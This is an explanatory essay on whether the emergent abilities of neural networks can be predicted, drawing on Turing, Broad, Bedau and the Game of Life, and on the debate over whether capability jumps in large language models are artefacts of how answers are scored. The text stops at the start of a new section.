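# Can emergent properties of artificial neural networks be predicted, and who must prove what AI can never do?

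## What is the dispute about?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on data. Today's chatbots, image generators and champion Go programs use such networks, and people disagree about what they will ever be able to do. Some hold that networks, or machines in general, will never do certain things that humans do. Others answer that large networks keep doing things nobody predicted, so nobody can be sure what future networks will be unable to do.

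BBC Science Focus' *Wild ideas in science* grants that AI systems beat people at chess and Go, but claims that AI "can never imitate human thought". In Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors denies that AI thinks as humans do, since it lacks even a two-year-old's grasp of cause and effect. The article contrasts his view with that of Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Olle Häggström, who consider it possible and perhaps likely that future systems will beat humans in most aspects of cognition. These two positions are compatible, because Gärdenfors is talking about existing systems and the other three about possible future ones. A fair amount of the wider dispute is also between people talking about different systems. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), however, do contradict the three. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they make the "modal and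 universal" claim that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the all-round intelligence of a human being.

The answer from unpredictability, or the cannot-rule-out argument, is that nobody can be confident that a future network will lack any particular human trait. This is because large networks have shown abilities that their builders neither programmed nor foresaw, and nobody can derive a network's overall behaviour from its design. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, describes this predicament as "creation without understanding". Lay versions of the argument often assume more than they should. For example, a participant in the online forum thread *Is A.I. more than the sum of its parts?* asks how anyone could anticipate every behaviour of a system that emulates human reasoning, and so assumes most of what the sceptic denies about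 the machine.

Both sides can make empty claims. Saying that AI will "never" do something is empty if no test could show it false, and saying that AI will do it "some day" is empty if no date could show it false, because both claims survive whatever happens. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* makes the point about "some day" with two forecasts. In 1961 Claude Shannon expected something close to science-fiction robots within 10 to 15 years, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind recently called AGI within ten years "a safe bet". The article calls this "an infinitely renewable prediction". Shannon's forecast did have a date, and it failed, so only the habit of renewing the forecast is safe from refutation. Häggström (2017) makes the point about "never" in a blog post about debaters who each declare their own view correct until the opponent proves otherwise.

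### What training does

The simplest useful network fits in one line of algebra. In the notation that Landgrebe and Smith use, it computes

g(x) = C · σ(A·x + b)

where x is the input, written as a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say, or a code for each word). The tables of numbers A, b and C are the parameters, the adjustable part. The symbol σ stands for a fixed and very simple function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. Without some such bend, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. "Deep" networks repeat the step through many layers. A large language model, the kind of network that produces text, has billions or trillions of parameters.

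Training starts from random parameters. The program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and computes the loss, a number that measures the mismatch. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the piece of text that comes next. If the network gives that piece a probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. A method called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find which small change to each parameter would lower the loss. The program makes all these changes, then repeats the process with more text for a very long time.

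Nothing in that loop specifies grammar, arithmetic or jokes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody types in facts such as "apples grow on trees", although trained models do pick them up. The builders choose the network's layout and size, the data, the loss and the rule for changing parameters, but not the final parameter values, which determine the model's behaviour. Nor can they simply read that behaviour off the trained network, because the hidden layers, those between input and output, often show no pattern that a person can interpret, as Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* explains. In CSET's phrase, a new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed". This is one of several senses of "emergence", some of which have nothing to do with prediction. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021)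 cites a definition of emergent behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

Builders have some influence over how a model turns out. They choose data with a purpose, and they often train a finished language model further on feedback about its answers. But here too they specify a target and a procedure, and then have to test the model to find out how close they came and what else the training produced.

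### What would count as human-like

The dispute is over claims about new kinds of ability, since nobody doubts that machines will get faster and more accurate at things they already do. Learning a new skill from a few examples is one such ability. Making a funny joke would be another, as would pursuing a goal that no one assigned.

Unexpected abilities have appeared in neural networks before. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes "few-shot" learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without further training. On one translation task, GPT-3's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 5 to 25 as the number of parameters grew from 100 million to 400 million. Steinhardt calls this ability unexpected and stresses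 that no one had explicitly trained the models for it. The argument that we cannot rule out what AI might someday do relies on cases like this. But not every surprise supports that argument, because an unforeseen ability may have nothing especially human about it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-3 multiplying two-digit numbers without explicit training, and a pocket calculator can do that too.

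The examples so far are all observable behaviour. Understanding and experience are different, because a person can grant that a machine shows every behaviour and still deny that it understands or experiences anything. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson did this in a 1949 lecture, which Turing quotes in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Jefferson would accept that machine equals brain only when a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (Blog of the APA, 2020) summarises a related view held by the philosopher John Searle, that brains may do things digital computers in principle cannot, because transistors lack the necessary physical properties.

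Others don't separate the two so sharply. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument from defenders of current AI that people never look inside one another's heads to check for understanding, but infer it from conversation and problem-solving. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further and claims that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". That qualification matters because if understanding could be absent while all behaviour stayed the same, no conversation would settle whether a network has it. Searle's position partly avoids this problem because physical properties can be studied, but someone would first have to say which ones matter.

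The evidence for the cannot-rule-out argument is a record of unexpected behaviour. That record may support caution about what future networks will do, but without a separate premise linking behaviour to feeling, it is not evidence about whether they will feel anything.

### Four blanks in "AI can never do X"

The claim that a network can never write a good sonnet is too vague to check as it stands. It doesn't specify which systems it covers, exactly what they have to do, what counts as success, or how much time and help they get.

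The dispute depends first on which systems a claim covers. "A network" could mean one particular model, every model with the same architecture, every neural network, or any machine at all, and evidence about a narrow class does not necessarily apply to a wider one. A piece in ACM Queue explicitly limits its claim, saying that today's language models will never be innately scientific "unless new algorithmic paradigms are developed". *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) discusses a broader claim. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller saw GPT-2 fail to complete "Three plus five equals" and judged the problem beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. Guerzhoy suggests that GPT-3 falsified the claim about all pure LMs, but this does not affect the claim about GPT-2.

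The task must also be specified carefully, including whether someone else picks the sonnet's subject and whether the poet has to defend the poem afterwards. One of Turing's specimen questions is a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the imagined reply is "I never could write poetry." Plenty of humans would say the same, so they too would fail a test that required sonnets on request. Jefferson requires felt emotions, which changes the task from producing a poem to having an inner life while producing it. Turing responded by proposing an oral examination. His imaginary examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The machine replies that it would not scan and, when the examiner offers a winter's day, that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

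The word "good" can also refer to very different standards. A low standard requires only fourteen lines that rhyme and scan. A much higher one requires a blind panel of poets to rank the machine's work level with that of published colleagues. Almost every human who writes sonnets fails a third standard, a place in anthologies a century from now. Sceptics and enthusiasts who leave the word undefined can each change the standard to suit their side after seeing the machine's results.

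The last considerations are time and resources. A network might get one attempt, or a thousand attempts with a human editor picking the best. It might have been trained on every sonnet in English or on none. The prompt matters too, and testers often discover effective prompts late. CSET notes that telling a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematical tasks, and that evaluations can generally show the presence of a capability but not its absence. A sceptic who means "never" literally is making a claim about all future networks of the class.

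With the blanks filled in, the claim might read: "Before 2035, no neural network trained only on text will, on its first attempt and without human editing, write sonnets on ten randomly chosen subjects that a blind panel of published poets judges as good as their peers' sonnets." This is clumsy and may well be false, but both sides could agree on what would refute it.

Turing set an example from the optimistic side with a prediction that specified the class of machine, the task, the standard of success, the time allowed and a date. His paper replaces the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a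 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

Recent versions of the game show how much each of these settings matters. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, and 36 per cent of the time without that persona. The version without the persona passes by Turing's standard, because interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time and his limit was 70. It did not reliably pass by Jones and Bergen's standard, which is whether interrogators do better than chance, because students could pick it out, although participants from an online panel could not.

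Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin suspects that short limits explain the positive results in other studies. That may be right, but the experiment used GPT-4, an older model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time. The language of the conversation is also part of the task. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games played in Finnish, which the experimenters had expected to be harder for a machine. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is close to what guessing would produce, though the sample is small.

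### What Turing said about "never"

Turing's paper also describes a type of critic who grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

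Turing remarks that people usually offer no support for these statements, and he guesses that they are generalizing from the machines they know. A man who has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and showing little variety of behaviour, concludes that every machine must be like that. Turing compares him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thinks many of these limits came from the tiny storage capacity of familiar machines, and that complaining about their lack of variety is just another way of complaining about their lack of storage.

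This diagnosis is persuasive, but it explains why people believe the claims without showing that the claims are false. It also applies to the opposite argument, "Networks have surprised us before, so they will surprise us again." Like the sceptic's argument, this is an induction from the machines people happen to have seen, and Turing's warning that "the works and customs of mankind" make poor material for induction applies to both. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his own view, and said that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting and doing the experiment. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's essay, his friend Robin Gandy thought Turing had meant the paper more as "propaganda" than as philosophy.

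Turing answers some items on the list individually. In response to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, he distinguishes errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion. An idealised machine is by definition free of the first kind, but it can still make the second, for example by drawing a false conclusion from limited evidence. A machine in the imitation game could also get its sums wrong on purpose.

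Turing took the most trouble over an objection from Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, made no claim to originality and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, Turing read her as saying that the evidence she had gave no reason to credit the Engine with originality, not that she had proved it could have none. He then considered a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he calculated in a hurry. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

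Turing's reply is weaker than it looks, because this kind of surprise reflects what the observer didn't know, while Lovelace was talking about whether a machine can originate anything. A commenter on Häggström's post accuses Turing of substituting surprise for origination. Turing expected this objection. He predicted that his critic would attribute the surprise to a creative act by the person surprised, and he thought this led back to the argument about consciousness.

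Turing gives a better answer at the end of the paper, where he proposes to build a machine like a child's mind and teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. He writes that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's sentence fits a programmer who has a clear picture of every step, but people who train neural networks are in the teacher's position, so it fits them badly.

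People who quote that remark tend to leave out the rest of the sentence, where Turing adds that the teacher may still be able, to some extent, to predict what the pupil will do. Elsewhere in the paper he describes the opposite case. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program had nothing human about it and he knew exactly how it worked, but an outsider had no hope of predicting its behaviour.

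## Does calling a property emergent mean it cannot be predicted?

Anyone who saw only the replies of Turing's Manchester program could not predict the next one, but anyone with the code and enough time could have worked it out. So a claim that something "cannot be predicted" is incomplete unless we specify what the predictor knows and may do. People who call the abilities of neural networks "emergent" often leave this open, although philosophers have attached at least three kinds of unpredictability to the word. A property may be impossible to predict even with complete knowledge of the parts. It may be predictable with that knowledge, but only by running the system and watching. Or it may be unpredictable with present theories but predictable with better ones.

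Some definitions of emergence don't involve prediction. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, counts a property as emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts do not. Gold is shiny, for example, but a single gold atom is not. He adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty.

### What an archangel could not deduce

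The classic account of underivability in principle comes from the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925). He called a property of a whole emergent if it "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone and in other combinations. Broad contrasted a clock with silver chloride. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave if they know how it is put together and have learnt the mechanics of springs and wheels elsewhere. But Broad thought that someone who had studied silver alone, chlorine alone and every other compound of either would still have to examine silver chloride itself to learn its properties.

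To rule out mere difficulty as the reason a prediction fails, Broad replaced the physicist Ernest Rutherford with "a mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and sees atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, the archangel can predict the properties of silver chloride no better than we can. If chemistry is not emergent, he could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine, that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to one of nitrogen, that it dissolves readily in water, and how it affects the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But the archangel could not know that these changes would produce any smell, let alone the particular smell of ammonia, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

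The silver chloride example is about how matter behaves, and the ammonia example is about experience. The philosopher David Chalmers gave definitions in a 2006 essay that help separate such cases. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. According to the passage copied into the blog post *Two concepts of emergence* (brontosaurusrex, 2020), if anything is strongly emergent with respect to physics, nature needs new fundamental laws to account for it. Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case of strong emergence.

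Even this kind of emergence doesn't make a property permanently unpredictable. Broad held that people can discover an emergent law only after observing an instance of it, but that they can then use it to make predictions, like any other law. For example, a chemist who has examined one sample of silver chloride can predict the properties of the next.

### How chemistry stopped being the best example

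Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible case of emergent behaviour, but soon afterwards, in 1927, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms bond. Hendry's *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* quotes Paul Dirac's confident claim of 1929 that physicists now had the underlying laws for the whole of chemistry, and that the remaining difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve.

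McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, argues that the British emergentists, a tradition that ran from John Stuart Mill to Broad, made no philosophical mistake and that advances in science brought them down. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this and offer evidence that philosophical criticism caused the collapse. On either account, physicists began to derive chemical bonds within a few years of Broad's suggestion that nobody could.

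The episode removed Broad's best example of emergence but did not refute his definition. It also shows why it is risky to claim that some physical behaviour is permanently unpredictable, since a behaviour nobody can derive looks exactly like one nobody has derived yet. Broad recognised this risk. He kept writing "so far as we know" about chemistry, and he conceded that apparent emergence in the physical world might always come from ignorance of fine structure or from "our mathematical incompetence".

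The derivation is also less complete than people usually suggest. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, but they are different substances. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure*, points out that such compounds have identical Hamiltonians. A Hamiltonian is the expression for a system's energy from which quantum calculations start, so the calculation alone does not pick out one structure. Chemists usually fix the positions of the nuclei first and then solve for the electrons. This assumes part of the answer, and philosophers still argue about whether it counts as a derivation. Quantum mechanics also did not solve Broad's problem about the smell of ammonia.

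In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples is ammonia. The relevant laws are symmetric between left and right, and so in effect is ammonia, because its nitrogen atom keeps flipping from one side of the three hydrogens to the other. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is far too large to flip in any reasonable time, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. A physicist who had studied only small molecules might never think to ask about handedness.

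In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that a property is emergent only relative to a theory. When a piece of copper and a piece of zinc are partly immersed in sulphuric acid and joined by a wire, a current flows. The current is emergent relative to a theory with no laws about batteries, because a physicist could not predict it from that theory, but it is not emergent relative to a theory that includes those laws. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that calling the current emergent without naming a theory was meaningless. Whether a property is emergent also depends on which facts about the parts the predictor starts with. If one of the known facts about hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid with oxygen, the transparency of water follows at once. On their view, "emergent" describes the state of knowledge at a given time, and a property can lose the label when knowledge improves,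 as the chemical bond did.

### Known rules, unknown outcome

Prediction can be hard even when the theory is complete. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rules and external conditions "but only by simulation", meaning by working through the system's history step by step. Unlike Chalmers's weak emergence, this definition doesn't depend on what anyone expected.

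Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead, with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with two or three survives, and all other cells die or stay dead. These rules completely determine each step from the one before.

Here is a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino, with living cells marked #, and the same cells one step later:

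```
step 0      step 1
. # #       # # #
# # .       # . .
. # .       # # .
```

The centre cell had four living neighbours, so it died. The empty cells at the top left and bottom left each had exactly three, so they came alive. The other living cells had two or three and survived, which leaves six. Continuing by hand gives seven living cells at step 2, nine at step 3 and eight at step 4. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the pattern will grow for ever is to keep applying the rule. The R pentomino spreads over the grid, throws off smaller moving patterns, and settles after 1,103 steps into a stable state that fits a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau thinks that even someone who could calculate perfectly would have to go through the steps, though she would do it faster.

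The same rule also produces patterns that are easy to predict. A "glider" is a group of five living cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. We can work out, without running the steps, that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will be a million cells along after four million steps. Gliders are emergent in McKenzie's sense, because the pattern moves and no cell does, yet their movement is predictable.

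There are statistical shortcuts too. In general, nobody can tell by inspection whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider. But someone who runs many random patterns can measure how often this happens, and then predict fairly well what proportion of the next thousand will do so.

Bedau admits he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate can't be derived without simulation. His evidence is that nobody has found another way. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that even a process with no computational shortcut is unpredictable only by the most demanding standards, so rougher forecasts may still be possible. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that underivability isn't enough for emergence and that the large-scale states must also have a compressed description. Without such a condition, a patternless jumble could count as emergent.

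Groups of gliders and other patterns in Life can act as logic gates, and Conway showed that such gates can form a universal computer. No single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, so none can tell, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever settle down. In 2009, Mile Gu and co-authors proved a related result about an idealised magnet, an infinite lattice of tiny interacting magnets in a repeating arrangement. They showed that many of its large-scale properties cannot in general be computed from a complete description of the tiny magnets.

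These proofs rely on infinite systems that allow computations of unlimited length, so they don't apply directly to neural networks. A trained network has a fixed number of layers and parameters, and it produces each piece of text in a fixed number of operations. In principle, someone could feed it every possible prompt up to a given length and record the results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts that are 100 pieces long, so this would take far too much computation to be practical, but the problem is not undecidable. A network that could run forever and write to an unlimited external memory would be closer to the systems in the proofs, though no real machine has such a memory. The proofs also rule out only a method that works for every case. Someone may still settle a particular case, as happened with the R pentomino.

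### Which kind of unpredictability do networks have?

A trained network is more like Broad's clock than his silver chloride. Its builders know exactly what each unit does and how the units combine, because they wrote the formula. A computer can derive the output from the parameters and an input. Training is also a computation, so Broad's archangel could deduce the finished network, and anything it would go on to write, from the data, the starting parameters and every random choice made along the way. A network's behaviour is therefore derivable in principle. Whether any experience accompanies that behaviour is a version of Broad's question about the smell of ammonia.

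It is more plausible that people can discover a network's abilities only by running the system. Havlík tentatively extends Bedau's definition to training, suggesting that the only way to find out which abilities a network will acquire is to train it. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as replacing them all with new random values. This is good evidence that nobody will foresee a trained network's exact parameters, but weaker evidence about its abilities, because engineers routinely restart training from new random values and often get much the same overall performance. Similarly, the details of a random Life pattern are unpredictable, but the proportion of patterns that produce gliders is predictable. Havlík says only that predicting abilities in advance is "very difficult and probably impossible", and nobody has proved that there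 are no short cuts. Extrapolating from a small trained network to a large one would be a short cut if it worked.

There is much less doubt that network abilities cannot be derived from present theory. Nobody has a general theory that predicts what a network will be able to do from its design, data and training procedure. On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, that statement is relative to what researchers know today. It therefore supports caution about the next few networks better than it supports any claim about what people will never be able to foresee.

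### Are the abilities of networks emergent at all?

Havlík thinks the abilities of neural networks are emergent in a substantive sense. The ability to recognise cats belongs to the whole network, not to any single neuron or layer. It arises from many simple units interacting nonlinearly, and he holds that nobody can deduce it from a description of what each unit does. He therefore objects to definitions that tie emergence to sudden improvements as networks grow. If engineers had built only very large networks, they would have no small ones for comparison and could not call any ability emergent by that standard, even though the abilities would have arisen in the same way. This is a good objection to the definition, but it does not show that the abilities are emergent under a better one.

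Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also deny that emergence requires a jump, but they require much more than Havlík does. On their account, a system has emergent properties only if a simpler, higher-level description is enough to predict its behavior. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking the position of every molecule. They take this to be what Anderson meant by "different". If they are right, emergence makes prediction easier, so calling a property emergent should suggest that it can be predicted.

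They are especially strict about systems that learn. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do it. In a language model, training has adjusted every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human text. If the text has in effect programmed an ability into the model, they would hardly call the ability emergent. A sudden improvement wouldn't change their minds, since an ordinary program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last missing piece. Test scores therefore can't show whether an ability is emergent, and researchers have to look inside the network for a compact representation that it uses.

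One candidate is OthelloGPT. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had given it. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible but uncertain case of emergence. A later study claimed that the supposed board was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the network relies on it to choose moves. They are more impressed by work on an image network whose internal encoding changed in kind at the same point in training as its performance, and they call that an emergent capability. They conclude that the evidence on language models is provocative but incomplete. They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they reserve for solving many problems with a few compact ideas rather than a vast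 collection of separate skills.

Krakauer and colleagues have the stronger case about what the evidence shows. A network can do things its units cannot, but so can a pocket calculator, since no single transistor can multiply. Havlík's argument therefore depends on underivability, which he supports largely by analogy with other complex systems. But the stricter standard is of limited use for predicting what the next network will do. Finding a compact representation of the board inside OthelloGPT would help explain the moves it already makes, and failing to find one would not make a larger network's abilities easier to predict. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of which tasks language models will master just by getting bigger and which would require a change in the network's internal organisation.

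## Do new abilities appear suddenly as networks grow?

Havlík disagrees with Krakauer and colleagues on many points, but both sides deny that an ability must appear abruptly to count as emergent. In machine learning, however, "emergent" usually does describe abilities that appear abruptly, and the cannot-rule-out argument relies heavily on such cases. If abilities appear without warning, one network's failure at a task is poor evidence that a larger network will fail too.

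In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly. The suddenness appears in their graphs of test scores against training computation, where scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range and then rise well above it.

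One of the graphs shows scores on addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. The GPT-3 models' scores stay close to zero while training computation grows by several orders of magnitude, then jump at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models make a similar jump only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

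Two model families crossed the threshold at different sizes, so it can't be a fixed property of arithmetic. Wei and colleagues emphasise this point. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while another Google model, PaLM, beat chance with 62 billion. They suggest that better training data may partly explain PaLM's result.

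They also describe a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change, so GPT-3's failure to improve with size did not reflect a permanent limit.

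### How steady progress can look like a jump

The best-known objection dates from 2023. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and a correct answer is L tokens long. If mistakes are independent of one another, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p multiplied by itself L times, or pᴸ. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

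| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls all the way down the table, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero until p passes 0.5. That score then jumps from 11 to 90 per cent as p goes from 0.8 to 0.99.

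The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the loss is the same on every token, the chance of getting ten tokens right is e^(−10 × loss). When a larger model has a loss of 0.1 per token instead of 0.2, p rises only from 0.82 to 0.90, but the share of perfect ten-token answers rises from 14 to 37 per cent. This share can therefore rise steeply even though loss tends to fall smoothly as networks grow.

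Small tests make the effect look even sharper. A model that answers one question in a thousand perfectly will score zero on a hundred-question test nine times out of ten. It then looks wholly incapable, although it has already improved somewhat.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that mistakes aren't independent. A model that doesn't know how to carry digits will probably get several digits of a sum wrong together. When mistakes cluster, perfect answers are more common than the formula predicts. If all ten tokens were always right or wrong together, the chance of a perfect answer would be p. The formula therefore shows how an illusory jump could arise, but measurement is needed to tell whether a particular jump arose that way.

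### What happened when researchers changed the scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues had models in the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, the familiar jump appeared for results of four or five digits. The models improved smoothly with size when the same answers were scored by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct each one. The researchers also tested the models on many more questions, again crediting only perfect answers, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly as pᴸ with the length of the answer.

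This is strong evidence about arithmetic in GPT-3. For other tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues relied mainly on published results, because outside researchers could not query several of the models, including PaLM. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and nothing otherwise. LaMDA's answers were available, and its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, a more gradual measure.

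They also created an apparent jump on purpose. They trained small networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a score that counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that people who search enough graphs will find some jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though their figures multiply to roughly 88,000, which is still a large number of graphs to search.

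Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss was already improving while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, not that language models never have such abilities.

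### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes checking a supposed jump against other metrics, other subsets of the questions, other prompts and the mechanism inside the network. Some jumps still appear when the metric changes.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested saved copies from many points in training on twelve sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. Those four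 were MMLU, an exam covering many school and professional subjects, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct option. This measure has no cutoff between right and wrong answers, but it too began to improve only around the same loss.

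The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but they explain that this need not mean progress on the task. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to the options, so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random averages 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. A falling Brier score may therefore show only that a model is spreading its probabilities more evenly. This weakens the LaMDA evidence somewhat, because the smooth improvement in the Brier score could partly have come from such a change.

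These results also explain why the size at which an ability appears can vary. When networks are trained on the same amount of text, loss falls smoothly as they grow, so an ability that appears below a certain loss also appears above a certain size. A smaller network trained on more text can reach the same loss, and so gain the same ability. Du and colleagues point to Meta's LLaMA-13B, which beat the far larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

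Scores began to improve only after the loss fell below 2.2, and they then rose gradually rather than suddenly. That threshold applies only to the text the researchers used and their way of dividing it into tokens. They marked the word problems only by whether the final answer matched, so the objection about harsh scoring still applies to those.

One can also accept the mathematics of Schaeffer and colleagues and still hold that an ability appears suddenly to the people who use it. Somebody who wants a program to copy a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits. If the program has a 0.8 probability of copying each digit correctly, it fails about nine times in ten. If that probability rises to 0.99, it succeeds about nine times in ten. For this person, a fairly small improvement in per-digit accuracy has made a useless program usable. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that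 the best metric arguably depends on what people want. An all-or-nothing metric can be the right one for judging whether a tool works and still be a bad guide to whether anything abrupt happened inside the network.

### The luck of the starting point

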